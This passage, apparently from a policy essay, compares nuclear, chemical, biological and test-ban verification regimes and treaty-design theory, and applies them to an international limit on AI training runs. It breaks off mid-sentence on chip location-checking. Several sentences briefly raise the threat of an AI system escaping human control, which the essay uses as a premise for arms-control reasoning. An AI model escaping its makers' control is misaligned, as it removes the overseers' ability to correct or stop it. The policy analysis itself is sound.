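To rule out a hidden programme, an agency has to look at the whole country. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that the IAEA believes it can give credible assurance about undeclared material only where a state has both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. But the protocol is voluntary. In mid-2025, 28 years after the IAEA's Board approved it, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had not brought a protocol into force. They included Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other through ABACC.

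The annual findings show how much depends on what each state has signed. The IAEA reached these conclusions for 2024:

| States | What they had signed | What the agency could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Full safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| 61 | Full safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol | Declared material stayed in peaceful use. The agency was still assessing whether there was any undeclared material |
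| 31 | Full safeguards agreement only | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| 8 | Partial agreements (the five recognised nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan) | The selected facilities or items raised no concern |
| 15 | An old exemption for states with little nuclear material | Nothing |

The exemption in the last row dates from 1974 and suspends most reporting and inspection. The Board called it a weakness in 2005 but could not cancel it, because each state had to agree to the change. Twenty years later, 13 states were still operating under the old version.

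Since Iraq, the agency has also changed how it decides where to look. For each country, analysts map the routes by which the government could get material for a bomb, including through secret plants, and estimate how long each would take. A route of two years or less gets more attention than one of five years or more, so Canada and Fiji can receive very different treatment under the same rules. The agency has applied the latest version of this method to 45 countries, all with an Additional Protocol and a clean record. In almost all of them, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell.

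Baker finds no known major failure where a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol were both in force. That record is encouraging, but states that mean to cheat are less likely to sign the protocol, and the record excludes programmes that nobody has found. The agency also still depends on others for its best leads. National intelligence services give it tips about suspicious sites when they choose to, and an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002.

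### Inspecting the chemical industry

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW has to monitor a vast civilian industry as well as old weapons stockpiles. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses, and a plant that makes pesticides may be able to make chemical weapons too.

The Convention therefore sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents such as sarin, along with immediate ingredients that have almost no peaceful use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medicine and research on protection. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

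Companies above certain production thresholds report to their own government, and the government reports to the OPCW. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* lists the deadlines. Figures for the past year are due within 90 days of its end. Plans for the coming year are due at least 90 days before it begins for Schedule 1 chemicals, and at least 60 days before for Schedules 2 and 3. An AI agreement could use the same arrangement for planned training runs, though AI changes a lot in a year.

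OPCW inspectors then visit some of the declared plants. They made about 240 industry visits a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. A Schedule 2 plant gets 48 hours' notice and an inspection of up to 96 hours. A Schedule 3 plant gets five days' notice and a visit that usually lasts one day. These visits are routine, so a visit does not mean that a company is under suspicion.

Companies feared that inspectors would learn their recipes. For the most intrusive inspections, the Convention therefore provides for managed access, a set of rules that let the host hide things unrelated to chemical weapons. Staff may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may insist that inspectors test samples only for chemicals on the three lists, so that the tests do not reveal other ingredients. They may open only some of the buildings, provided that the inspectors choose which. In return, the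 host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to such weapons. Inspections of data centres would raise much the same conflict, because developers would want to keep their models' parameters secret.

### The inspection nobody has asked for

Any member of the Convention can demand a challenge inspection in another member state, and the suspected government has no right to refuse. The procedure is fast by diplomatic standards:

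1. The accusing government sends its request to the director-general, with the location and the reasons for its suspicion.
2. The Executive Council, 41 governments that oversee the OPCW between its annual conferences, has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or outside the Convention. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all the members, which is 31 votes. The accuser and the accused cannot vote.
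3. The suspected government learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.
4. Within 12 hours of the landing, it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. Inspectors can later check the traffic themselves.
5. The inspectors must get inside within 108 hours of landing, under managed access, and can stay for up to 84 hours.

A government would therefore have about five days to clean up between learning the location and letting the inspectors in. That may be enough to move papers or drums of chemicals, though traces of a nerve agent can last much longer. The same delay would be more serious in a data centre, where a technician can delete files in minutes.

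No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The threat of one may have deterred some cheating, but states may also have had reasons to avoid asking. An accuser has to reveal some of its intelligence. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim that they have cleared it, and it may respond with a challenge of its own. After decades without a request, making the first one would also be a dramatic step. When Syria was suspected of chemical attacks, the OPCW used fact-finding missions instead. Members' fear of using this power makes it less valuable than the treaty text suggests, and an AI agreement might do better to make short-notice visits so common that requesting one is not seen as an accusation.

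The OPCW's clearest success is the destruction of chemical weapons stockpiles. Eight countries declared chemical weapons, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of over 72,000 tonnes. Russia, which had the largest stock, finished in 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared munition, a rocket filled with sarin, in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. Both countries wanted to get rid of these old, dangerous weapons, but they had trouble paying for the work and making it safe.

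The total includes only what governments declared. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia announced that its stocks were gone, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Soviet-designed nerve agent. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it.

### Sensors for everyone, verdicts for no one

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban every nuclear explosion. It has never entered into force, but its preparatory organisation in Vienna has already built most of the monitoring network. Baker counts about 300 sensor stations. The full plan has 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and it combines four kinds of sensor:

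- Seismic stations pick up shock waves in the ground.
- Hydrophones and related instruments listen for explosions in the oceans.
- Infrasound stations detect pressure waves in the air that are too low for people to hear.
- Radionuclide stations filter the air for radioactive particles, and many also test it for radioactive gas.

Suppose a country explodes a bomb in a tunnel. The shock waves reach different stations at slightly different times, and computers in Vienna use those differences to work out where the waves began. Analysts can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake by the waves, because an explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake comes from rock sliding along a fault. Neither method proves that an explosion was nuclear. For that, analysts need radioactive gas from the explosion, which may leak out days later or not at all. They use weather records to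 trace the gas back to its source.

The organisation sends the recordings and its analysis to every member that wants them, so a small country's scientists can study the same evidence as the Americans. The staff describe an event and its likely location, but they do not declare that a government has broken the treaty. Each government decides what the event was. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, and Baker finds no major failure in its record.

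This division of labour suits governments that would never accept a verdict from an international official. It also lets them disagree for political reasons about what the evidence means. For an AI limit, the closest equivalent would be meters in large data centres that report to all members at once. But these meters would have to sit inside the suspect's own building, with the suspect's consent, while test-ban stations can work from thousands of kilometres away, some of them in countries with no connection to the test.

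If the test-ban treaty took effect, members could also request on-site inspections, but each one would need the approval of at least 30 of the 51 governments on the treaty's executive council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. An evenly split council would therefore block a test-ban inspection but not a chemical weapons one.

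### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has nearly as many members as the Chemical Weapons Convention. It bans members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. A small office in Geneva helps with meetings and paperwork. Members have been supposed to exchange annual reports on their laboratories since 1987, but many do not send one. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council.

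The Soviet Union helped to write the Convention and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the programme used Biopreparat as cover, a nominally civilian organisation for vaccines and medicines that the government set up at about the time it was preparing to ratify. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials said they doubted this, but nobody had the right to inspect the plant, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action in the Security Council. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted its existence in 1992.

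Wasil and colleagues take this case as a warning against relying on states to report on themselves. But inspectors might not have caught the Soviet Union. The equipment that grows anthrax can also grow the ingredients of a vaccine, and a laboratory can quickly destroy a dangerous culture and regrow it from a tiny sample. Iraq fooled nuclear inspectors for years, even though nuclear equipment is much larger. American satellites photographed some of the Soviet biological sites, but the photographs did not establish what went on inside. A hidden mid-sized AI cluster would pose a similar problem.

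Inspections might also have helped by showing that the United States was complying. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, toured American sites in December 1991 as part of an exchange of visits. He later said that Soviet officials had justified their programme by claiming that the Americans had a secret one, and that the tour convinced him there was no such American programme. Without an inspectorate, an honest member has trouble proving that it is complying, and its rivals can use their suspicion as an excuse for their own violations.

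Members spent several years negotiating a system of declarations and visits for the Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared for the commercial secrets of its biotechnology companies. American officials also said the visits would not catch a determined cheat.

### What members gain from an agency

An agency gives small states evidence that does not come from a superpower, though how much they get varies widely. Members of the test-ban treaty can have the raw recordings. The IAEA keeps most of what its inspectors collect confidential, so its members see reports and conclusions. A country without a nuclear industry still has to trust the agency's international staff, but that staff includes Americans, Russians and Chinese, so it would be hard for it to invent a finding unnoticed.

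The expertise is also permanent. According to the IAEA, its roughly 2,500 employees include a core group of over 275 inspectors. These inspectors know individual plants from years of visits and can notice changes. The agency has its own laboratories near Vienna. When the Security Council suddenly needed a team for Iraq in 1991, the IAEA had experienced people to send.

The main advantage of a treaty agency may be that its inspectors visit routinely. The IAEA makes about 3,000 visits a year, mostly to countries that nobody suspects of cheating, and a quarrel between two members does not normally stop its inspections in either. Under New START, a bilateral treaty, inspections never resumed after relations between the United States and Russia collapsed. A government can still shut out an agency's inspectors, but defying a body that represents most of the world has worse consequences than refusing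 a rival.

### What an agency costs

€190 million a year is cheap for a service that covers almost every country, but members still resent paying it. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* sets the 2026 regular budget for all the agency's work at €442.1 million, with "zero nominal growth", meaning no rise even for inflation, although the amount of nuclear material under safeguards keeps increasing. According to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the regular budget pays for inspections, but improvements in equipment and methods increasingly depend on voluntary contributions from members. This gives rich countries influence over which tools the agency has. An AI inspectorate would come under budget pressure sooner, because it would have to keep up with faster changes in technology and compete with AI companies for staff.

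Politics can also affect who runs and staffs an agency. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, accusing him of bad management. Bustani said that his real offence was trying to bring Iraq into the Convention, which might have weakened the case for war. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The head of an AI agency would have to judge companies and governments far more powerful than the agency, and might fear being dismissed as Bustani was. Governments can also influence the choice of inspectors, since a state may reject individuals whom the IAEA proposes to send.

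Decisions can be slow because delegates prefer to agree unanimously. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention work by consensus, so a single government can block a new measure. The IAEA Board and the OPCW's Executive Council can vote, and do in hard cases, but their members often spend a long time looking for wording that everyone can accept. In a two-party commission, either side can also block any decision, but it takes only one conversation to find out what the objection is.

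Finally, an agency exposes secrets to more people. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) shows that Reuters saw a confidential IAEA report on an Iranian enrichment plant on 13 November 2026, the same day the agency sent it to its members. Leaks like this can be useful, because they make it harder for governments to hide bad news. Spying is a more serious danger. In the 1990s American intelligence used UNSCOM, a separate UN inspection team in Iraq, to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and the disclosure in 1999 badly damaged UNSCOM's claim to be neutral. A state that let international inspectors near its most advanced AI models would worry that one of them might copy the parameters for a rival, giving it the capability the agreement was meant to control.

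## When does it pay to bargain two by two, and when to write one treaty for all?

A government that wants concessions from other countries can offer them all one treaty or negotiate a separate deal with each. Thompson and Verdier (2014), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, treat this as a choice between two kinds of waste. The government that organises an agreement, which they call the founder, has to give every other state a reason to join, such as money, technology or protection, or threaten to punish those that stay out.

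With separate deals, the founder repeatedly bears the transaction costs of negotiating an agreement, monitoring it and settling disputes, which it would bear only once with a single treaty. But a single treaty in its pure form has the same terms for everyone, so the terms must satisfy the most reluctant state. The other states would have joined for less, and the excess the founder gives them is called the member surplus.

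To compare the two, number the states from the cheapest to the most expensive. Let t(i) be the payment that state i needs, N the number of states, and T the cost of making and maintaining one contract. The founder then pays:

one treaty: N × t(N) + T

separate deals: t(1) + t(2) + … + t(N) + N × T

Suppose that ten states need payments of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 6 and 12, and that each contract costs 5.

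| Approach | Payments | Contracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty for all ten | 10 × 12 = 120 | 5 | 125 |
| Ten separate deals | 30 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 80 |
| A treaty for the seven cheapest and three separate deals | 7 × 2 + 3 + 6 + 12 = 35 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 55 |

The single treaty is expensive because it pays nine states 12 each when they would have accepted much less. The mixture costs least. The seven cheapest states have similar prices, so a common offer overpays them by only 5 in total and saves the 30 that six more contracts would cost. Extending the treaty to the eighth state would raise the payment to each of the first seven from 2 to 3, adding 7 in payments to save one contract costing 5. The extension would be worthwhile if a contract cost 8.

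The founder can also leave a state out. If each membership is worth 15 to the founder, the last state is not worth adding, because it costs 12 plus 5 for the contract.

### What tips the balance

Thompson and Verdier draw four predictions from the model:

1. If only transaction costs are high, founders will write one treaty.
2. If only the member surplus is high, they will make separate deals.
3. If both are high, they will combine the two, either by adding side deals to a treaty or by giving members different terms within it.
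4. Founders will leave out the most states when both are high, and fewer when only one is.

Transaction costs are high when many domestic groups have a stake in the talks, when governments cannot tell what the others would settle for, and when cheating is tempting and hard to detect. The member surplus depends on how unevenly the burden of complying falls and on how much the activity affects other countries. The model multiplies these two factors, so the surplus is small if either is close to zero.

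Thompson and Verdier use foreign investment as their example of separate deals. Governments have signed more than 2,700 bilateral investment treaties but no general one. These treaties are easy to negotiate because most start from a standard text, and investors in the host country notice a breach at once. Human rights agreements are mostly single treaties open to all states. Thompson and Verdier argue that abuses do little direct harm to other countries, so the founders never wanted to offer reluctant states much to join.

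Climate is a mixed case. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol gave rich countries different targets, and Japan, Canada and Russia got extra credit for forests and other carbon sinks before they ratified it, but only 38 countries accepted binding targets. These cases fit the model fairly well, though Thompson and Verdier did the scoring themselves and admit that transaction costs are very hard to measure. Trade fits less well, because they score it high on both counts, which should mean many outsiders, yet more than three-quarters of all states had joined the trade regime by the mid-1990s.

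All of this assumes that the founder knows each state's price. If it doesn't, every state has a reason to exaggerate what joining would cost it. In the example above, all ten would say they needed 12, and ten separate deals would then cost 170, more than the single treaty. The founder does better to announce one offer and see who accepts. An offer of 2 would attract the seven states with the lowest prices without haggling, and the other three would stay out. Uncertainty about what states would accept is therefore an argument for uniform terms, even though such terms lose the most reluctant states.

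### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty found its members

Verdier had earlier applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008), he treats the NPT as a contract. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain already had the bomb and wanted others to promise not to build one. Most of the others cared chiefly about their neighbours. Two rival neighbours are both better off if neither has the bomb than if both do, but each would like to be the only one with it and dreads being the only one without. The payment that such a country needs is:

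payment = intensity of the rivalry − cost of building weapons − penalty for staying out

A country might also take the payment and cheat. To prevent this, the founders have to threaten a second penalty, which depends on q, the chance that a cheat escapes detection:

penalty for cheating = (intensity of the rivalry − cost of building weapons) × q ÷ (1 − q) + penalty for staying out

The ratio q ÷ (1 − q) is 1 if inspectors miss half of all cheats and 9 if they miss nine in ten. Poor verification therefore requires much harsher threats, and because threats are hard to make credible, the founders will leave more countries out. The formula also implies that a heavier penalty for staying out requires a heavier penalty for cheating, because the reluctant countries it pushes into the treaty are the most likely to cheat.

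Verdier sorts the countries without nuclear weapons into three groups. The treaty alone was enough to persuade the first group, because it offered access to civilian nuclear technology and countries that stayed out risked losing their supplies. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco had little use for a bomb and ratified quickly. Sweden's choice was less clear. Its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans in 1963 that it could build weapons fairly quickly, but its decision would depend on what West Germany did.

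Countries in the second group needed something extra. Norway had ruled out nuclear weapons once it was under American protection in NATO. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. The purchase fell through. Blum recounts that Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil under a 1994 agreement with the United States and Russia, in return for economic help and security assurances. Verdier models such promises as credible. But Russia broke its promise to Ukraine when it seized Crimea in 2014, which gives any country offered a similar bargain today a reason to doubt it.

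The third group wanted more than the founders would offer. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and Brazil, Argentina and South Africa held out for decades. The founders restricted nuclear exports to such countries, though not consistently. The United States maintained full military aid to Pakistan through most of the 1980s.

Verdier tested the argument by measuring how soon each of 157 countries ratified the treaty, leaving out the five recognised nuclear powers. Countries in a long-running military rivalry ratified at a rate 41 per cent lower than otherwise similar countries. A defence guarantee from the United States or the Soviet Union raised the rate by 71 per cent. Richer and more populous countries, which could more easily afford a weapons programme, were slower to join.

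The result for rivalry is more convincing than the one for guarantees. Guarantees have a clear effect only after Verdier separates out the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries, whose members joined the NPT late. He has no ready explanation for this exception. NATO's guarantee was almost twenty years older than the NPT, so it was hardly offered in exchange for signing, and American allies may have joined early partly because they agreed with American aims. Verdier also could not test the central claim about transaction costs, because that would require comparing many treaties and he studied only one.

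His data also show what happens when founders disagree. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a suppliers' group to coordinate their controls, but it soon split. The United States, Canada and Australia, which dominated uranium supply, wanted tight limits, while France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to build sensitive plants for customers abroad. The group did not meet for thirteen years, and between 1977 and 1991 countries ratified the NPT at about half the rate of the years before and after. A country that can buy what it wants from one founder has less reason to accept another's terms. The recovery in ratifications coincided with the end of the Cold War, though, so renewed cooperation among suppliers can't explain all of it.

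### Whether more members make a weaker treaty

Enforcement is another reason to keep an agreement small. Koremenos and colleagues expected governments to restrict membership more as enforcement became harder. Members of a large group can more easily let others bear the burden, and punishment is hard to target. If one of three members breaks the rules, the other two may have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it, which hurts them both as well. Strict entry conditions also help keep out states that never meant to comply.

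In *Rational Design* (2001), the article that sums up their project, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal report that all three case studies that tested this reasoning contradicted it, two with qualifications. The reasoning implies that an AI limit should start with very few members, because the temptation to cheat would be strong. But governments rarely expel a member for breaking rules. And if German factories are poisoning a river that flows into the Netherlands, an agreement without Germany is useless to the Dutch. Shutting a country out of an AI limit would likewise leave it free to do what the others fear.

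The same project found better support for the idea that states rely more on a central body when there are more of them and when they have trouble observing one another. Such a body can collect information once for all of them and tell an accident from a deliberate breach. It is hard to observe what a data centre computes, which could justify an inspectorate even for a small group of states.

A related worry is that a treaty can be broad or deep but not both. Depth means how much a treaty makes its members change what they do. If a treaty requires only what its members already do, they will comply but nothing will change. Blum notes that large conferences tend to produce vague obligations, since the text has to suit so many governments. Some of those governments may not join anyway. During the negotiations for the International Criminal Court, the United States got the court's jurisdiction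 narrowed and then stayed out. In two-party talks, a government that demands a weaker text is at least bound by the result.

Founders may be able to get around this trade-off by admitting states in stages. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that founders get more cooperation if they admit states in order of how much each wants. The keenest states can then agree on strict rules before the reluctant ones have a vote. Downs and colleagues compared this idea with the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. Chacha and Nussipov similarly argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that a large group's first agreement suffers from the trade-off, but they expect later ones to escape it.

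This sequence would be awkward for AI. The states most eager for a limit may well be those with no advanced AI industry, and strict rules among them would restrain almost nobody. The countries with the most to give up would have to join first.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments to an assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. He finds that the trade-off disappears for a broad class of problems once members may do different amounts, as with Kyoto's separate targets. A training threshold leaves less room for such differences, because a country allowed to train much larger models than the others would be what they feared. Members could still differ in how many chips they kept, how often they were inspected and how much they paid. Bernauer, Kalbhenn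 and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, also find the simple trade-off misleading, because depth has several dimensions. Negotiators could keep the training ban strict and compromise on other terms.

Blum advises looking for the smallest group that can do the job. Two countries were enough for cuts in nuclear arsenals during the Cold War, because the British, French and Chinese arsenals were so much smaller. Extra negotiators can slow the talks without adding anything. John Maynard Keynes called the 1944 Bretton Woods conference on the world's monetary system "the most monstrous monkey-house assembled for years". Britain and the United States did the real bargaining there, and the other delegations could only accept or reject the result.

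Blum also warns that two-party deals and general treaties can help or hinder one another. A side deal can make a treaty's vague promise precise, or reward a country for joining. But if holdouts get rewards, other countries learn to hold out. North Korea left the NPT and then demanded American commitments as a condition of returning. An early deal can also obstruct a wider one. In 1959, Egypt and Sudan divided the Nile's waters without regard to the eight other countries on the river, and Blum reports that such agreements were still hindering a settlement among all ten almost fifty years later. If the United States and China set the rules on AI by themselves, countries that joined later might similarly resent the terms.

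### When the founders are rivals

Both models treat the founders as one player who makes the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The United States and the Soviet Union could act this way over the NPT, despite the Cold War, because they already had nuclear weapons, were keeping them, and wanted no other country to have them. An AI limit would have to bind its founders first. The most likely founders are the United States and China, but each one's main reason to refuse is the other, and no richer or stronger power could pay them both to stop.

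Each side would have to accept limits of its own in return, as the superpowers did in SALT I and New START. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls such agreements rivalry-specific, because the parties fit them to the balance between particular adversaries. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, the United States, Britain and Japan reduced their battleship fleets to fixed ratios. General measures, by contrast, set broad rules meant for every state.

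Neither cost formula includes the risk that one rival complies with a bargain and the other does not. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* (Kreps, 2018) describes the resulting dilemma, in which governments have reason to want a firm legal agreement because they fear being cheated, but also fear being tied down by one. The loss from misplaced trust could be far larger than anything a founder would spend on lawyers or side payments.

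Suppose the leading powers agreed between themselves and then tried to bring in everyone else. By Thompson and Verdier's criteria, both kinds of waste would be high. Cheating would be tempting and hard to detect. The burden would also be very uneven, since a country without large data centres gives up little today by promising not to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, while one with a big AI industry gives up a great deal. In their model, the best design is then a common treaty for the many states that give up little and separate terms for the few that give up a lot, which seems sensible. The model also predicts that the founders will leave out more states than in any other case, but that prediction does not fit a global limit on AI.

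In both models, each member adds a fixed amount to the founder's gains, so leaving one out loses only that amount. The NPT has worked roughly like this. It is less useful because India and Pakistan have the bomb, but it still matters that Sweden and South Korea do not. But if one excluded country could build an AI system that escaped human control, the restraint of all the others might be worth nothing.

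This would also change the price. In the ten-state example, suppose all ten memberships together are worth 150 to the founder, but the agreement is worthless without the last state. The other nine cost 38 and the last contract costs 5, so the founder would still gain by paying the last state anything under 107, even though that state would join for 12. Thompson and Verdier avoid this problem by letting the founder set the price, but in real talks a country that knew it was indispensable could demand much more than the minimum it would accept.

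Negotiators might protect themselves with a clause under which the treaty binds nobody until named countries have ratified it. Thompson and Verdier leave such clauses out of their model. These clauses appeal to rivals because neither has to stop before the other does. But every country on the list gets a veto, and such a clause has kept the nuclear test-ban treaty from taking effect since 1996.

The security guarantee, the most valuable side payment in Verdier's account, might not work as well for AI. It helped with nuclear weapons because a superpower could threaten to retaliate if a neighbour used them against the protected country. A similar promise might reassure a country that feared an enemy's AI-guided weapons, but nobody can deter an AI system that has escaped its makers. But a government that takes this danger seriously would need little inducement to accept a limit, since the limit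 protects its own people too. How much the founders would need to offer would depend partly on what other governments believed about the risk, and those beliefs could change much faster than an old rivalry between neighbours.

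## Who should check compliance with an AI limit, rivals or neutral inspectors?

Any state that joins an AI limit will want evidence that the others are complying, but collecting that evidence can expose military secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main reason states make so few arms control agreements. For example, an inspector who visits a missile factory to look for banned missiles also learns how the permitted ones work and how best to attack the factory. If the visit would reveal too much, the inspected state will refuse it, and without the visit the other state may refuse the agreement.

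### Two conditions for a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state, the builder, could secretly develop a new weapon, and another, the monitor, could respond with sanctions, an arms race or war. Both would do better under a deal in which the builder stays unarmed in return for concessions from the monitor.

The deal needs enough openness to make cheating a bad bet. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, this condition is:

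[p + d × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by avoiding conflict. G is how much better off the builder is if it gets the weapon than if the monitor catches and punishes it, and k is what the effort costs. The left side is the most the builder can expect to lose by cheating, since the deal ends if the monitor detects the effort or the weapon appears.

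Suppose S is 40, G is 200 and k is 5. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the monitor needs at least a 31 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the monitor needs at least an 84 per cent chance of detection. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring. AI probably belongs in this group, given how fast a large data centre could finish a banned training run.

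The deal also has to be safe for the builder:

monitor's best result from exploiting what it has learned + builder's best result from expelling the inspectors and arming ≤ total value of peace

If the left side is larger, no bargain can keep both states in the deal, because at least one of them would do better by leaving.

It follows that if inspections revealed only whether the builder was cheating, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon was. With good enough access, the monitor would notice any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a deal. This needs qualifying for AI, because a government that had closed its own training projects under an agreement might take months to restart them, so it could be worse off than if it had never signed.

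### Palaces, dockyards and missile factories

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup, which he discussed with his officials in recorded meetings. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. The security office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate it without learning how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman think there would have been no war in 2003 if inspections had not endangered Saddam. That is hard to know, because Washington had other reasons for wanting him gone.

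Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build in an open dockyard where spies and journalists could see it. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspections would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. If the French had seen what the head of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", they might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend them against Germany.

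The superpowers had the same difficulty. They could agree to SALT I once satellites were good enough to replace inspectors. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them itself because they would give Soviet inspectors access to American stealth technology. The INF Treaty became possible after negotiators settled for narrower access, such as a sensor at the Soviet factory gate that detected banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

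The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but Coe and Vaynman chose only a few cases. They also rely on what officials wrote at the time, and some may have exaggerated the danger of spying because they disliked the limits for other reasons. Even so, states fairly consistently made agreements when they could check compliance from outside, or when someone found an inspection that revealed little else.

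### How AI compares with missiles and satellites

Most weapons technologies also have civilian uses, and two features affect how hard they are to inspect. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. If the two look alike, inspectors need closer access. The second is how widely armed forces and companies use the technology. If they use it everywhere, an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others.

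| | Few other uses | Used throughout the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles in silos. The superpowers limited them and checked by satellite. | Warships and combat aircraft. States limited some of them, relying on spies or on narrow inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Plants that make nuclear fuel. States accepted intrusive inspections. | Anti-satellite weapons. The superpowers held three rounds of talks and agreed no limits. |

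The anti-satellite talks of the late 1970s and 1980s show how hard arms control becomes when weapons resemble civilian technology and inspections would expose secrets. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a complete ban, and that inspecting spacecraft closely enough to try would expose too many secrets.

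AI as a whole belongs in the same category as anti-satellite weapons, because the same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and companies and armed forces are adopting such models almost everywhere.

A training threshold is easier to inspect because it forbids every large training run, whoever orders it, so nobody has to decide whether a run is military. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years, when governments could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles. Inspectors would not have had to tell army lorries from civilian ones, but everyone would have lost the civilian ones. A limit on AI training also gives up civilian benefits to make checking easier. Inspectors would still have to tell training from inference, and a large run from a small one. Neither difference is visible from outside the building, but both leave physical traces, so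 on this scale a training limit is closer to nuclear fuel than to spacecraft.

The threshold does much less to protect secrets. Inspectors in a large data centre might work alongside hospital records, a bank's software and an AI company's unreleased models, while a reactor contains far fewer unrelated secrets. A limit covering every cluster above 16 H100s would also apply to military and intelligence computers. Governments could exempt these, but they would then be the obvious place to cheat. Negotiators would therefore need inspection methods that reveal very little about the work being checked.

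### What each method can show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of declared data centres into two tasks. Verifiers have to confirm that operators have described their declared work accurately and that it follows the rules, and they have to confirm that the chips are doing no other work. A cheat will exploit the weakest part of the verification system, so excellent monitoring of declared sites is of little use if nobody looks for hidden ones.

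In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated how long various verification methods would take to prepare, given strong political support.

| Method | What it shows | What it leaves open | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | Large data centres and their power supply | Whether the building holds AI chips | Under 1 year |
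| Register of chips and owners | Where each declared chip should be | Chips that nobody declared | Under 1 year |
| Visits to count chips | Whether the declared chips are there | What they compute | Under 1 year |
| Jointly watched exits | Whether anyone removes chips | What the chips compute | Under 2 years |
| Chips that answer location signals | Roughly where each chip is | What it computes | 2–4 years |
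| Secure processor sealed in beside each chip | What the chip computes | Whether someone has tampered with the processor | 2–3 years, including fitting |

Satellites could verify SALT I, but they cannot do the same for an AI limit. Infrared pictures and electricity records can show that a site uses a lot of power, but not whether the power is for AI or for something else, such as a climate simulation. Scher and Thiergart would therefore focus on chips rather than buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and inspectors could follow each new one from the factory to its data centre. Chips already in use would be harder to find, because there are millions of them and no central record.

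A chip could also report its own position. A server sends it a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away:

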